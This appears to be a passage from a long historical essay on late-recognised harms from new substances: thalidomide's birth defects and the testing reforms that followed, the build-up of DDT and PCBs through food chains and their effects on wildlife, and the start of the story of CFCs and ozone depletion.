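The United States had only 17 cases, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide there, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. The drug would have gone on sale automatically if the FDA had not objected within 60 days.

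Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. In February 1961 she learned about the nerve damage, which led her to ask about pregnancy as well. The application described the drug as a treatment for insomnia in pregnant women but contained no data on whether it was safe for them. She had learned from her earlier research on malaria drugs that a mother and her unborn young can react differently to the same substance, as Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* recounts.

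She did not predict the birth defects, and American law did not require her to, because the company had to show that its drug was safe. But the delay protected Americans only because doctors abroad discovered the harm in the meantime. The protection was also incomplete, because the company had given free samples to more than a thousand doctors, who passed them to an estimated 20,000 patients.

### Two weeks in early pregnancy

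Thalidomide causes malformations only if the mother takes it during a period of about two weeks, from day 34 to day 50 after her last period (days 20 to 36 after fertilisation). Edelgard Nowack established this in a 1965 paper, available in Newman (2014), *English translations of 3 early German papers*. From 945 case records, she kept the 82 that gave exact dates for the drug, backed by prescriptions, medical notes or statements. The injury depended on the day the mother took the drug, because the organs form one after another.

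| Injury | Cases | Days after last period when the drug caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outer ears | 14 | 34–38 |
| Missing arms | 10 | 38–43 |
| Phocomelia of the arms | 37 | 38–49 |
| Phocomelia of the legs | 18 | 40–47 |
| Thumb with three segments instead of two | 3 | 46–50 |

A few cases fell outside these ranges, and Nowack put most of them down to a late conception or a mistaken date.

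Vargesson cites reports that one 50 mg tablet taken during the window could cause defects in up to half of pregnancies. In a regular 28-day cycle, day 34 is less than a week after a missed period, so some women must have taken the drug before they knew they were pregnant. Mothers who first took thalidomide after the window had closed could have healthy children, which explains one of Warkany's puzzles.

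### Why rabbits showed the effect and mice did not

Mice have shown no typical thalidomide injuries even at 4,000 mg per kilogram, while 0.5 mg per kilogram is enough to cause them in humans (*Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*). Rats occasionally produced deformed young, but more often the embryos died and the mother's body reabsorbed them. In April 1962, Somers reported that pregnant rabbits given the drug had produced newborns with shortened front legs.

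Researchers took almost fifty years to find a protein that could explain the injuries. In 2010 Ito and colleagues found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, part of the machinery that cells use to mark proteins for destruction. In the key test, zebrafish with an altered cereblon that binds the drug only weakly were resistant to its effects (Kim and Scialli, *Thalidomide*, 2011).

The next step was to find which proteins the cell destroys as a result. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide and two related drugs and measured about 10,000 proteins. Only SALL4 fell significantly with all three drugs. It is a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off) that limbs need to develop. People born with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene have malformations so similar to those caused by thalidomide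 that doctors have mistaken them for victims of the drug.

Mice have two separate protections against the drug, because their cereblon differs from the human version at a critical amino acid and their SALL4 also differs. When Donovan and colleagues put human cereblon into mouse cells, the drug still did not destroy mouse SALL4. In human cells, the drug did destroy mouse SALL4 after they changed five of its amino acids to the human ones. Rabbit cereblon has the same critical amino acid as human cereblon.

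SALL4 may not explain every injury. Zebrafish and chickens also have the mouse type of cereblon, yet very high doses of thalidomide damage their fins and limbs. The drug also stops new blood vessels from growing, and Vargesson gives more weight to that effect.

### What people knew about drugs and the womb

When Grünenthal apologised in 2012, its chief executive said that the company had followed the scientific knowledge and industry standards of the 1950s. According to RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, he regretted that the tests done before the launch could not detect the danger to the unborn. He was right about the tests, but only because nobody had given the drug to pregnant animals. Donovan and colleagues write that the lack of limb defects in rodents helped the drug win approval in Europe, but Botting found that the first proper tests on pregnant animals came only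 after the drug was withdrawn.

The company's defenders can point to a belief most scientists held until the 1950s, that the placenta protected a child in the womb from outside influences (Nangle, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *A Barrier to Understanding Teratogenicity*). But the human placenta matures between weeks 8 and 12, after the period in which most such malformations arise. Even after McBride had his three cases, a professor of pharmacology in Sydney twice declined to test the drug on animals.

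Yet there was published evidence against this belief. In the 1930s researchers had produced piglets without eyes by depriving pregnant sows of vitamin A. In 1941 the Australian eye doctor Norman Gregg linked malformations to rubella (German measles) in early pregnancy. In the early 1950s doctors used aminopterin, a cancer drug, to induce abortions, and found that some foetuses were malformed.

None of these examples quite matches thalidomide, which severely harmed embryos but did little harm to most adults. Rubella is an infection, the sows lacked a vitamin, and aminopterin is poisonous to adults too. A chemist in 1957 could have accepted all three and still believed, wrongly, that a drug that left the mother well would leave the child well.

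The stronger evidence against Grünenthal is that another company had already tested a sedative on breeding animals. In a study of meprobamate published in 1954, F. M. Berger fed the drug to rats for 12 weeks, mated them and examined the young. Botting uses this study to reject the defence that such tests were not customary. But one example does not prove a custom, and the same test might not have revealed thalidomide's danger. The rats would probably have had smaller litters, which a company could have explained away. A test on rabbits would have been much more likely to reveal the harm.

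### Ignorance of the injury, neglect of the nerve damage

Thalidomide came into wide use from October 1957. McBride made the first known statement that it injured the unborn in June 1961. Good evidence followed in November, and the companies acted the same month. On these dates, ignorance of this harm lasted more than three and a half years and uncertainty about it lasted five months, with almost no neglect once there was good evidence.

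The date of the first statement could still change. PharmAsia News' *Thalidomide Maker Covered Up Dangers, Aussie Court Filings Show* reports that company files disclosed in an Australian court case suggest Grünenthal covered up warnings of harm to foetuses long before the withdrawal. Vargesson says people still dispute when the company knew. If the files do show this, the company spent part of the period concealing the danger rather than being unaware of it.

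The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the effect. In the published evidence, nobody before 1961 had suggested that thalidomide could deform a child's limbs, so society was ignorant of that injury. But specialists already knew that a drug could malform a foetus, and that knowledge had not reached the people who decided what to test. If the effect is described as malformation in general, the ignorance was institutional. It was also easy to correct, since Somers began his rabbit experiments in response to the withdrawal and published the results only five months later.

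Grünenthal had reports of nerve damage from thalidomide in 1959 but neglected them, and kept selling the drug without prescription until 1961. Withdrawing the drug over the nerve damage in early 1960 would probably have spared most of the children who were injured in the womb, just as strict control of asbestosis would have prevented many cancers. A prescription rule alone would have prevented fewer of these injuries, because doctors were giving thalidomide to pregnant women.

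### The new tests and what they miss

In 1962 the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA oversight of trials on people. The effectiveness requirement alone would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was a good sedative. Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963, and the European Economic Community adopted its first directive on medicines in 1965.

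Routine testing on pregnant animals was the change that mattered most for the unborn. The British guidelines called for tests on rabbits and either mice or rats. Researchers were to give three different doses throughout pregnancy, count the dead and malformed foetuses, and stain the skeletons to reveal small defects. In 1966 the FDA laid the basis for separate studies of fertility, malformations and the period around birth.

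Botting has no doubt that these tests would have caught thalidomide. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* disagrees, quoting a toxicologist who found that the drug caused malformations "only occasionally" across dozens of strains and species. Botting is right about this drug, because the required species included the rabbit, in which thalidomide does cause malformations. But testing more species also produces more false alarms, because some drugs that malform animal foetuses do not harm human ones. Kim and Scialli doubt that routinely using a second species has improved testing.

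Testing would still miss some harms. The British guidelines had researchers kill the young at weaning, too early to reveal harm like that from DES, a medicine whose effects appeared a generation later. Rare effects are also hard to detect. If a drug malforms one foetus in 100, a test that examines 50 foetuses has about a 60% chance of finding no malformations.

Tests in rabbits can also give misleading results. Lenalidomide, a cancer drug derived from thalidomide, harmed rabbit foetuses only at doses that were toxic to the mothers, and in 2011 Kim and Scialli wrote that it did not appear to share thalidomide's effect on the unborn. In 2018 Donovan and colleagues found that lenalidomide, like thalidomide, destroys SALL4 in human cells.

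Evidence from pregnant women remains scarce because trials almost always exclude them. *Specialty grand challenge editorial innovative approaches for pharmacoepidemiologic research in pregnancy* (Gerbier and Panchaud, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 98% of the drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010 have an "undetermined" risk of causing birth defects.

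## DDT and PCBs, 1929–1979: build-up through food chains

The insecticide DDT and the industrial oils called PCBs did much of their damage to animals that had never been near where they were used. This made the harm harder to trace than thalidomide's, which doctors could investigate by starting from what the injured children's mothers had taken. DDT and PCBs are chlorine compounds that break down very slowly and dissolve in fat. Small animals stored them, and predators that ate those animals stored more, until birds and seals at the top of the food chain carried thousands of times the concentration in the water around them.

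### What the first tests of DDT measured

A chemist first made DDT in 1873, but nobody had a use for it until 1939, when Paul Müller showed that it kills insects. Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues, in *DDT*, trace its fame to a typhus outbreak in Naples in 1943. Health teams treated 1.3 million people in three weeks and had the epidemic under control by January 1944. American Heritage's *Deadly Dust* reports that a clipping service gathered nearly 21,000 newspaper items about DDT in eighteen months of 1944 and 1945, most of them glowing. When Müller received a Nobel Prize in 1948, the presenter counted DDT's persistence among its merits, because one spraying kept killing insects for months.

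Biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service and partner agencies tested DDT for harm in 1945. *DDT* (Cottam and Higgins, 1946) summarises the results. The biologists sprayed 117 acres of Maryland forest from the air, at 2 pounds per acre, and counted the birds before and after. Over the following week, bird numbers fell by 12% in the sprayed area, 10% in an adjacent unsprayed area and 5% in another unsprayed area about a mile away. These differences were too small to blame on DDT. They also sprayed 37 nests directly, at 5 pounds per acre. The eggs hatched and the chicks grew as well as those in 36 unsprayed nests.

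Fish and crabs fared much worse, and at 5 pounds per acre some forest birds died too. Cottam and Higgins advised using less than 2 pounds per acre to protect birds, and a fifth of a pound or less to protect fish.

These were sensible tests of whether a spraying killed animals. But most lasted only days or weeks, and the biologists counted dead animals and live chicks without measuring the DDT in the survivors. In one experiment, they let bluegill sunfish gorge on flies sprayed with DDT. No fish died, and Cottam and Higgins recorded this as no effect. The experiment had reproduced one step of a food chain, and in hindsight the natural follow-up was to measure the DDT in the fish.

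In the quail tests, small doses of DDT were probably adding up. Adult quail showed no effect from a single dose below 200 mg per kilogram of body weight, or roughly 30 mg per bird. But when young quail ate DDT every day for 53 days, some died even at the lowest level tested, 50 parts per million (ppm) of their food, or about 0.6 mg a day. Cottam and Higgins wrote that the long-term effects needed much more study, and that the worst damage to wildlife might come on farmland, where growers would spray heavily.

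### Why some substances multiply along a food chain

Chemists use the octanol-water partition coefficient to measure how much more readily a substance dissolves in fat than in water. They shake the substance with water and octanol, an oily alcohol that behaves much like body fat, and let the two liquids separate. The coefficient is the concentration in the octanol divided by the concentration in the water. It is about 0.5 for drinking alcohol and more than a million for DDT. For PCBs it ranges from tens of thousands to more than a hundred million, depending on how many chlorine atoms the molecule has.

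A fish takes up such a substance through its gills as well as in its food. Hamelink (1969), in *The Dynamics of DDT in the Lentic Environment*, argued that pesticides pass from the water into a fish's blood and from the blood into its fat, and that the pesticides that dissolve least in water become most concentrated in fish. A fish can also lose some of the substance back to the water. Birds and seals have no gills, so they take in nearly all of it with their food and have few ways of getting rid of it, which is one reason they carried the highest concentrations.

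For an animal that takes in a substance only by eating, a simple calculation gives the build-up from one step of the food chain to the next. Let *C* be the concentration in the animal and *C*(food) the concentration in what it eats. Each day it gains

*E* × *F* × *C*(food)

where *E* is the fraction of the substance that passes from the gut into the body, and *F* is the weight of the day's food as a share of body weight. Each day it also loses *k* × *C*, where *k* is the fraction of its load that it breaks down or excretes. The concentration rises until the loss equals the gain, and at that point

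*C* ÷ *C*(food) = *E* × *F* ÷ *k*

This ratio is the biomagnification factor. For an animal that absorbs 80% of the substance, eats a tenth of its weight a day and eliminates 0.5% of its load a day, the factor is 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.005 = 16. If the same factor applies at three successive steps, the top predator's concentration is 16 × 16 × 16, or about 4,100, times that of the food at the bottom. The table changes only the rate of elimination.

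| Eliminated per day (*k*) | Time to lose half the load | Factor per step | Factor over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 139 days | 16 | 4,100 |
| 0.08 | 9 days | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 0.16 | 0.004 |

A substance that animals can hardly break down becomes more concentrated at each step of a food chain, while one that they break down quickly becomes less concentrated, even if it dissolves well in fat. Real food chains are less regular because growth dilutes the substance and females pass some of it on in their eggs or milk.

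The calculation also shows why short tests mislead. With *k* = 0.005, an animal needs about 15 months to reach 90% of its final concentration. After 30 days, the length of the Fish and Wildlife Service's feeding tests on mice, it would have reached only 14%.

### Clear Lake and Lake Michigan

In 1945 Geoffrey Woodard and his colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that DDT accumulated in the fat of dogs and passed into their milk, which partly explained how it could build up through food chains. In 1958 Roy Barker, a biologist in Illinois, traced DDT from sprayed elm trees to the earthworms beneath them, and then to robins that died after eating the worms.

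The case that made build-up through food chains famous came from Clear Lake in California, where clouds of gnats annoyed anglers and holidaymakers. Officials treated the lake in 1949, 1954 and 1957 with DDD, a close relative of DDT that does less harm to fish. They used very little, about 0.02 ppm of the lake's water in each of the last two treatments. In the winter after the 1954 treatment, people found about a hundred dead western grebes, which are diving birds that eat fish. Investigators found no infectious disease. After more deaths in 1957, someone analysed the birds' fat.

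Eldridge Hunt and Arthur Bischoff, of the state's fish and game department, published the results in 1960. The grebes' fat contained 1,600 ppm of DDD, about 80,000 times the concentration that officials had put into the water. That comparison overstates the build-up because it measures only the birds' fat. If fat makes up about a tenth of a grebe, the whole bird still carried about 8,000 times the concentration in the lake. More than a thousand pairs had nested there before the treatments, and about 30 pairs remained in 1960. Chemists soon could not detect DDD in the water, so testing only the water would have made the lake seem clean.

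In the mid-1960s Joseph Hickey's group at the University of Wisconsin found a similar pattern in Lake Michigan, where DDT had washed in from farms and towns.

| Level of the food chain | Clear Lake: DDD, ppm | Lake Michigan: DDT and its products, ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Water or mud | 0.02 (water) | 0.014 (mud) |
| Small drifting or bottom-living animals | 5 (plankton) | 0.4 (crustaceans) |
| Fish | 40–2,500 (in fat) | 3–6 |
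| Fish-eating birds | 1,600 (in fat) | 99 |

Although nobody had sprayed Lake Michigan or its gulls, the concentration of DDT there rose about thirtyfold, tenfold and twentyfold at successive steps in the food chain. These increases are fairly close to the factor of 16 in the worked example.

### Thin eggshells

Birds of prey were disappearing in Britain too, and the biologist Derek Ratcliffe noticed broken eggs in many of the peregrine falcon nests he visited. In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, Ratcliffe (1967) counted 3 cases of breakage in 109 peregrine nests examined between 1904 and 1950, and 47 in 168 nests examined between 1951 and 1966. Nests with broken eggs rose from 2 in 35 to 12 in 48 among golden eagles, and from 1 in 24 to 8 in 27 among sparrowhawks. In most of the recent cases, the parents seemed to have destroyed the eggs themselves.

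Reports of broken eggs could have increased just because observers were more careful, so Ratcliffe needed something he could compare across decades. *DDE and birds of prey* (Patuxent Research Notes) describes how he measured shells he had collected or borrowed from museums and ordered them by date from about 1900. Those from after the Second World War were thinner. Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found the same change in three declining American species. It began in 1947, soon after DDT went on general sale, and amounted to 19% or more. In herring gull eggs from five states, shells were thinner where residues of chlorinated pesticides were higher.

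This was still a correlation, and other chemicals had come into use in the same years. Experiments with captive birds made the case much stronger. Kestrels that were fed DDE, the very persistent substance DDT breaks down into, laid eggs with thinner shells as the dose rose. The relation between DDE in the egg and shell thinness was the same in wild kestrels near Ithaca, New York. Their eggs held 33 to 42 ppm of DDE and had shells about 10% thinner than before DDT. DDE appears to interfere with the supply of calcium to the forming shell. Chickens and quail are much less sensitive, so a laboratory that tested only the usual farm and game birds could easily have missed the effect, much as tests on mice missed the effect of thalidomide.

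The 1945 experiment on nests could not have revealed eggshell thinning either, because the biologists sprayed eggs that already had shells. DDE thins shells by acting on the mother's body before she lays.

The British peregrine population crashed after 1955, and specialists attribute much of the crash to dieldrin rather than DDE. Dieldrin, a more poisonous insecticide used on seed grain, killed adult birds outright. But thin shells had appeared years before the crash, and they reduced the number of chicks that could replace the dead.

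### PCBs: the illnesses people knew about

PCBs replaced bulkier and more flammable materials in electrical equipment, and buyers valued them because they did not burn or decay. Manufacturers later put them into paints, sealants, plastics and carbonless copy paper. According to the European Environment Agency, countries other than the Soviet Union and China made 1.5 million tonnes of PCBs between 1929 and 1988.

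Histories of PCBs often begin in 1899 with chloracne, a painful and disfiguring skin disease. *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants* describes the first patients as PCB workers, but PCBs were not mass-produced until thirty years later. In their chapter for the European Environment Agency, Janna Koppe and Jane Keys say the patients worked in the wider chlorinated chemicals industry. The 1899 report therefore showed that compounds of this type could injure workers, but it was not a warning about PCBs themselves.

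The first direct warning came in 1936. Workers at the Halowax Corporation in New York who handled PCBs and related chemicals called chlorinated naphthalenes developed chloracne. Three died, and autopsies on two revealed severe liver damage. The company asked Harvard researcher Cecil Drinker to investigate, and the rats in his experiments also suffered severe liver damage. In 1937 he presented his results at a meeting attended by Monsanto, the American manufacturer of PCBs, General Electric, and federal and state health officials from two states. The president of Halowax closed the meeting by stressing the need to avoid "mob hysteria" among the workmen. The results appeared in a scientific journal the same year. Because the workers had been exposed to a mixture of chemicals, there was some doubt about how much of their illness came from PCBs, but that doubt was a reason for more tests.

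*Anniston, Alabama*, by the American campaign group EWG, reports Monsanto's defence that it did not know PCBs were harmful or persistent until the late 1960s. The defence is hard to accept for illness among workers. EWG, which has published many of Monsanto's internal papers, finds that the company knew of the liver damage by 1938 and mentioned it in warnings to some customers. In a 1971 memo, an employee boasted that the company probably had the world's best reference file on PCBs, going back to 1936. The defence is more plausible for the spread of PCBs through the environment, which nobody had traced.

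### How Jensen found PCBs by accident

In the mid-1960s the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen was measuring DDT in wildlife when he found other chlorine compounds that he could not identify. Their levels were much higher in white-tailed sea eagles than in fish from the same waters, so he concluded that animals could not easily break them down. Boiling the compounds in concentrated sulphuric acid did not destroy them either.

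Sources disagree about when Jensen identified the unknown molecules as PCBs. Koppe and Keys write that he discovered the molecules in 1966 and proved they were PCBs in 1969, while Bouwman and colleagues date the identification itself to 1966. The earlier date fits better, since Jensen published a report on PCBs in *New Scientist* in 1966 and Ratcliffe cited it in 1967. The 1969 paper contained the fuller survey, which found high PCB levels in a large part of the Baltic's animal life.

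Researchers soon found PCBs almost everywhere they looked, including the Arctic. Between 1976 and 1981, the Rhine carried 14 to 24 tonnes of them into the Netherlands each year. Dutch river eels contained 3 to 131 ppm of PCBs, and Dutch people's body fat contained about 2 ppm. In the Baltic, nearly 80% of female seals were infertile by the 1970s, and damage to their wombs correlated with their load of pollutants, particularly PCBs. The seals had also absorbed a lot of DDT, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two chemicals.

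PCBs went unnoticed for 37 years after mass production began, although DDT, a newer product, came under suspicion much sooner. Bouwman and colleagues give two reasons. People sprayed DDT into the open on purpose, so nobody was surprised to find it there. DDT also harmed birds, which many people watch, while PCBs did most harm to seals, which hardly anyone saw regularly except fishermen, who regarded them as competitors. Chemists also needed instruments that did not exist before the 1950s to detect PCBs. Public concern about DDT after Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) led Sweden to fund the laboratory that found them.

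PCBs were harder to assess than DDT because they are a mixture. There are 209 PCB compounds, which differ in the number and position of their chlorine atoms. In 1971 Monsanto withdrew its most heavily chlorinated products because of a common belief at the time that PCBs with fewer chlorine atoms were less toxic. Chemists later found that the position of the atoms also affects toxicity. The mixture also changes as it moves up the food chain, because animals break down some of the compounds and retain others. Mink that ate PCBs in contaminated Great Lakes fish suffered as much harm as mink that ate three times that amount in a commercial mixture. A safety test on the product as sold would therefore have underestimated the danger to predators.

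### Why "closed" equipment leaked

Manufacturers could answer early worries about PCBs by pointing out that most PCBs stayed inside sealed metal boxes. Governments at first accepted this distinction between sealed and open uses. Sweden banned "open" uses such as paints and sealants in 1972, and the industrial countries of the OECD agreed to do the same in 1973, but large amounts of PCBs continued to go into transformers and other "closed" systems.

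Sealed equipment contains PCBs only while somebody maintains it. Transformers rust and leak, burn in fires, and end up on scrapheaps. For decades, owners legally tipped PCB waste into rivers and open landfills. Some people spread PCBs on dirt roads to keep the dust down.

The worst accidents happened in food factories. In 1968, PCBs apparently leaked from a heating pipe into rice oil at a Japanese plant and poisoned about 1,800 people. They developed acne-like pustules over their whole bodies, swollen eyelids, headaches and a cough that could last for years. The Japanese called the illness Yusho, or oil disease. Of 11 babies born to women who had eaten the oil while pregnant, two were stillborn, and all 11 had dark brown skin and had grown too little in the womb. Heat had turned some of the PCBs into dibenzofurans, which are far more poisonous, so we can't tell from Yusho what unheated PCBs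 would have done at the same dose. But companies sold PCBs partly for carrying heat, so this kind of poisoning could happen in ordinary use.

The same kind of accident poisoned 2,000 people in Taiwan in 1979, and a quarter of the children born to the poisoned mothers died before age four. In Belgium in 1999, between 8 and 50 litres of PCBs and furans, probably from old transformers, got into animal fat that farmers fed to chickens. People noticed only because the dose was high enough to make the chicks swell.

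### How much of the delay was ignorance

In the table, "effective action" means the 1972 American ban on most uses of DDT and the 1979 end of American PCB production. Some countries acted earlier, and parts of eastern Europe made PCBs until the mid-1980s.

| Harm | Wide use | First stated | Good evidence | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT: deaths through the food chain | 1945 | 1958 | 1960 | 1972 |
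| DDT: thin eggshells | 1945 | 1967 | about 1970 | 1972 |
| PCBs: skin and liver disease in workers | 1929 | 1936 | 1937 | 1979 |
| PCBs: build-up in wildlife | 1929 | 1966 | 1969 | 1979 |

Nobody had conceived of eggshell thinning before it was found, and governments then acted on it quickly. The food-chain deaths are a less clear case. By 1945 toxicologists knew that DDT stays in fat and passes into milk, and naturalists knew that hawks eat smaller birds. Somebody could have combined these facts and at least asked whether DDT in small birds would harm the hawks that ate them. Toxicologists and naturalists worked in different professions, but they were not completely isolated from each other. Cottam and Higgins cited the Food and Drug Administration's studies in their first footnotes.

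Monsanto's conduct over PCBs after 1966 was plainly neglect. The company publicly denied that anyone had shown the chemicals in wildlife to be PCBs. But in a 1969 internal plan, it admitted that the contamination covered the United States, Canada and parts of Europe, and ruled out stopping production because that would cause "profits to cease and liability to soar".

Koppe and Keys argue that precaution in the 1930s would have prevented the whole legacy. A ban would have done so, but the more likely response to sick factory workers was better ventilation and protective clothing, which would not have kept PCBs out of the Baltic. With asbestos, by contrast, less dust meant less of both the known disease and the unknown one. The European Environment Agency makes a better argument, based on what people knew about the substance itself. PCBs were new to nature, long-lasting and able to spread from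 the outset, so if they got out and proved harmful, the problem would take many years to go away. The agency expected future surprises to be smaller if regulators screened chemicals for persistence and bioaccumulation.

### DDT, malaria and human health

DDT's defenders reply that it has saved a great many people from malaria. Workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest. A mosquito that bites an infected person cannot pass on the disease for about 12 days, until the parasites reach its salivary glands. DDT kills many mosquitoes within that time, and it works for 6 to 12 months, longer than any alternative the World Health Organization recommended in 2013. Spraying was the main tool of the eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which freed many regions of malaria.

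South Africa provides the best evidence that the choice of insecticide matters. It stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids, another group of insecticides. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids but not to DDT reinvaded the country and caused serious outbreaks. The government went back to DDT and cases fell, though Bouwman and colleagues call this situation unique to South Africa.

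The dates count against critics who go further and blame environmentalists for malaria deaths elsewhere. Scientists had reported resistance to DDT by 1951, and it was one reason the eradication campaign ended in 1969, before most countries restricted the insecticide. Those restrictions applied mainly to farming. The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, allows DDT for disease control until affordable local alternatives exist. When Bouwman and colleagues wrote, countries were using more than 5,000 tonnes a year for this purpose, 82% of it in India. By then mosquitoes in much of Africa and India were resistant to DDT.

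The evidence of harm to people is weaker than the evidence on birds. DDT and DDE collect in human fat and pass into breast milk, and people in sprayed houses carry more than others, but it is less certain that this makes them ill. In one American study, researchers tested blood that pregnant women had given between 1959 and 1967. Among those who were 14 or younger when DDT arrived in 1945, the third with the most DDT in their blood were five times as likely to develop breast cancer as the third with the least. The researchers found no such link among women who were older in 1945. If the result is right, studies that ignored age at exposure would have missed the link.

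In South Africa, mothers in villages sprayed with DDT were 33% more likely than those in unsprayed villages to have a son with a malformation of the urinary or genital organs. The villages also differ in other ways, and the researchers called for more work to establish the cause. The World Health Organization found the evidence on diabetes inconclusive, and studies of breastfeeding contradict one another. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classed DDT as "possibly" carcinogenic when Bouwman and colleagues wrote, and changed this to "probably" in 2015.

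Bouwman and colleagues accept spraying DDT where nothing else protects people as well, but want to reduce how much of it residents take in. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, because malaria is a certain and immediate danger in these villages, while the harm from DDT is probable at most. This reasoning applies to malaria control and never justified spraying DDT on crops.

### PCBs in 2026

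The Stockholm Convention took effect in May 2004. It required governments to stop using equipment that contains PCBs by 2025 and to aim for safe disposal of the waste by 2028. *A Review of Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) Pollution in the Air* reports that countries had eliminated only 3 million tons by 2015 and that 17 million tons remained. Total PCB production was far less than this, so the figures probably also include contaminated oil and equipment. To meet the 2028 target, countries would have had to destroy more than a million tons a year.

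Much of the rest is out of reach. Builders used sealants containing PCBs from the 1950s to the 1970s, and these still release vapour into the air of schools in the United States and Europe, according to *A Scoping Review of Neurotoxic and Behavioral Outcomes* (2025). Factories also still make small amounts as unintended by-products of other chemicals. Since the bans, the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed PCBs as a proven cause of cancer in people, as *Potential association between endocrine disrupting chemicals (EDCs) and gynecomastia* notes.

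Killer whales that eat seals or large fish have some of the highest PCB levels of any animal. In 2016 a female called Lulu died on the Scottish island of Tiree with 957 mg of PCBs per kilogram of fat, more than twenty times the level linked to infertility in Baltic seals. She had apparently never had a calf, so she had never passed any PCBs on in her milk. In 2018, nearly forty years after the United States stopped making PCBs, Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues calculated that the chemicals threatened 10 of the 19 killer whale populations they modelled with collapse within a century.

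## CFCs, 1928–1987: safe chemicals that destroyed ozone

Like DDT and PCBs, CFCs are very persistent. DDT and PCBs harmed the animals that swallowed them, but people can breathe small amounts of CFCs without ill effect. CFCs do their damage in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up and holds about 90% of the planet's ozone, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). Ultraviolet light there breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nobody suggested this could happen until 1974, so the European Environment Agency treats the years before then as a time of ignorance. In 1985, a British team reported a far larger ozone loss over Antarctica, which the 1974 theory had not predicted.

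### A refrigerant that did not burn or poison

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, two of them can burn, and leaks killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who had earlier put lead into petrol, began looking for a replacement with his colleagues. They chose CFC-12, a carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley filled his lungs with the gas and breathed out over a candle. He was unharmed and the candle went out, which was reasonable evidence that the gas had the low toxicity and non-flammability buyers wanted.

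After the Second World War, manufacturers also used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts. According to Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, production grew by an average of 6 to 10% a year between 1950 and 1986, and at 7% it would double about every ten years.

CFCs are safe because they hardly react with anything. In the lower atmosphere, rain usually dissolves a gas, or short-lived reactive molecules break it down by attacking its hydrogen atoms. CFCs barely dissolve in water and have no hydrogen atoms, so they survive where a less stable refrigerant would break down. They mix around the globe and, by Mégie's estimate, begin to reach the stratosphere within 3 to 5 years. Above most of the ozone, ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off them.

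### Lovelock's measurements

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, had invented a detector in 1957 that could find minute traces of chlorine compounds. In 1971 and 1972 he measured the air from a research ship sailing from Britain to Antarctica and back, and found CFC-11, a common aerosol propellant, everywhere along the route, at an average of about 50 parts per trillion. He was interested in the gas mainly for tracking the movement of air, since it had no natural source.

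Lovelock and two colleagues published the results in *Nature* in January 1973, writing that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard", a remark people now quote against him. He was right if he meant breathing the gas at that concentration, but wrong about the atmosphere, and within eighteen months two chemists had described the hazard. Lovelock later called the sentence a blunder and said he should have limited it to the levels of the time.

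James Lovelock's measurements showed that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was close to the total that industry had ever released, so almost nothing was removing it.

### The argument of 1974

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's early results in 1972 and wondered where the gas would end up. In late 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, examined the natural processes that might remove it. They found no important one in the lower atmosphere and concluded that CFCs would last for decades, until ultraviolet light destroyed them in the stratosphere and released their chlorine. They still had to work out what the chlorine would do.

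Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Pollock, in *Ozone and CFC's*, sets out how it forms and disappears naturally. Ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule (O2) into two single atoms, and each joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone (O3). Light repeatedly splits the ozone and it re-forms, until an ozone molecule happens to meet a single oxygen atom and the two turn back into ordinary oxygen. Chlorine speeds up this last step:

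Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

O3 + O → 2 O2

The chlorine atom acts as a catalyst. It takes an oxygen atom from the ozone, transfers it to a second oxygen atom and is left unchanged, so it can repeat the process.

How much ozone a chlorine atom destroys depends on how often other molecules capture it. If this happens once in every 1,000 rounds of the reaction on average, the atom destroys about 1,000 ozone molecules before each capture. In the two most important captures, chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, or chlorine monoxide (ClO) joins nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither product attacks ozone, but later reactions release the chlorine, which can then destroy more. This ends when hydrogen chloride sinks into the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. By then, a single atom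 may have destroyed up to 100,000 ozone molecules, according to a common estimate.

Without this recycling, CFCs would have destroyed very little ozone. Mégie reports that chlorine in the stratosphere rose from a natural level of 0.55 parts per billion to 3.8 in 1995. Ozone there reaches several parts per million, over a thousand times as much. If each chlorine atom had destroyed only one ozone molecule, the loss would have been less than 0.1%.

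In June 1974, Molina and Rowland published a paper predicting that rising CFC levels could reduce stratospheric ozone by 7 to 13% over the next hundred years, according to *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

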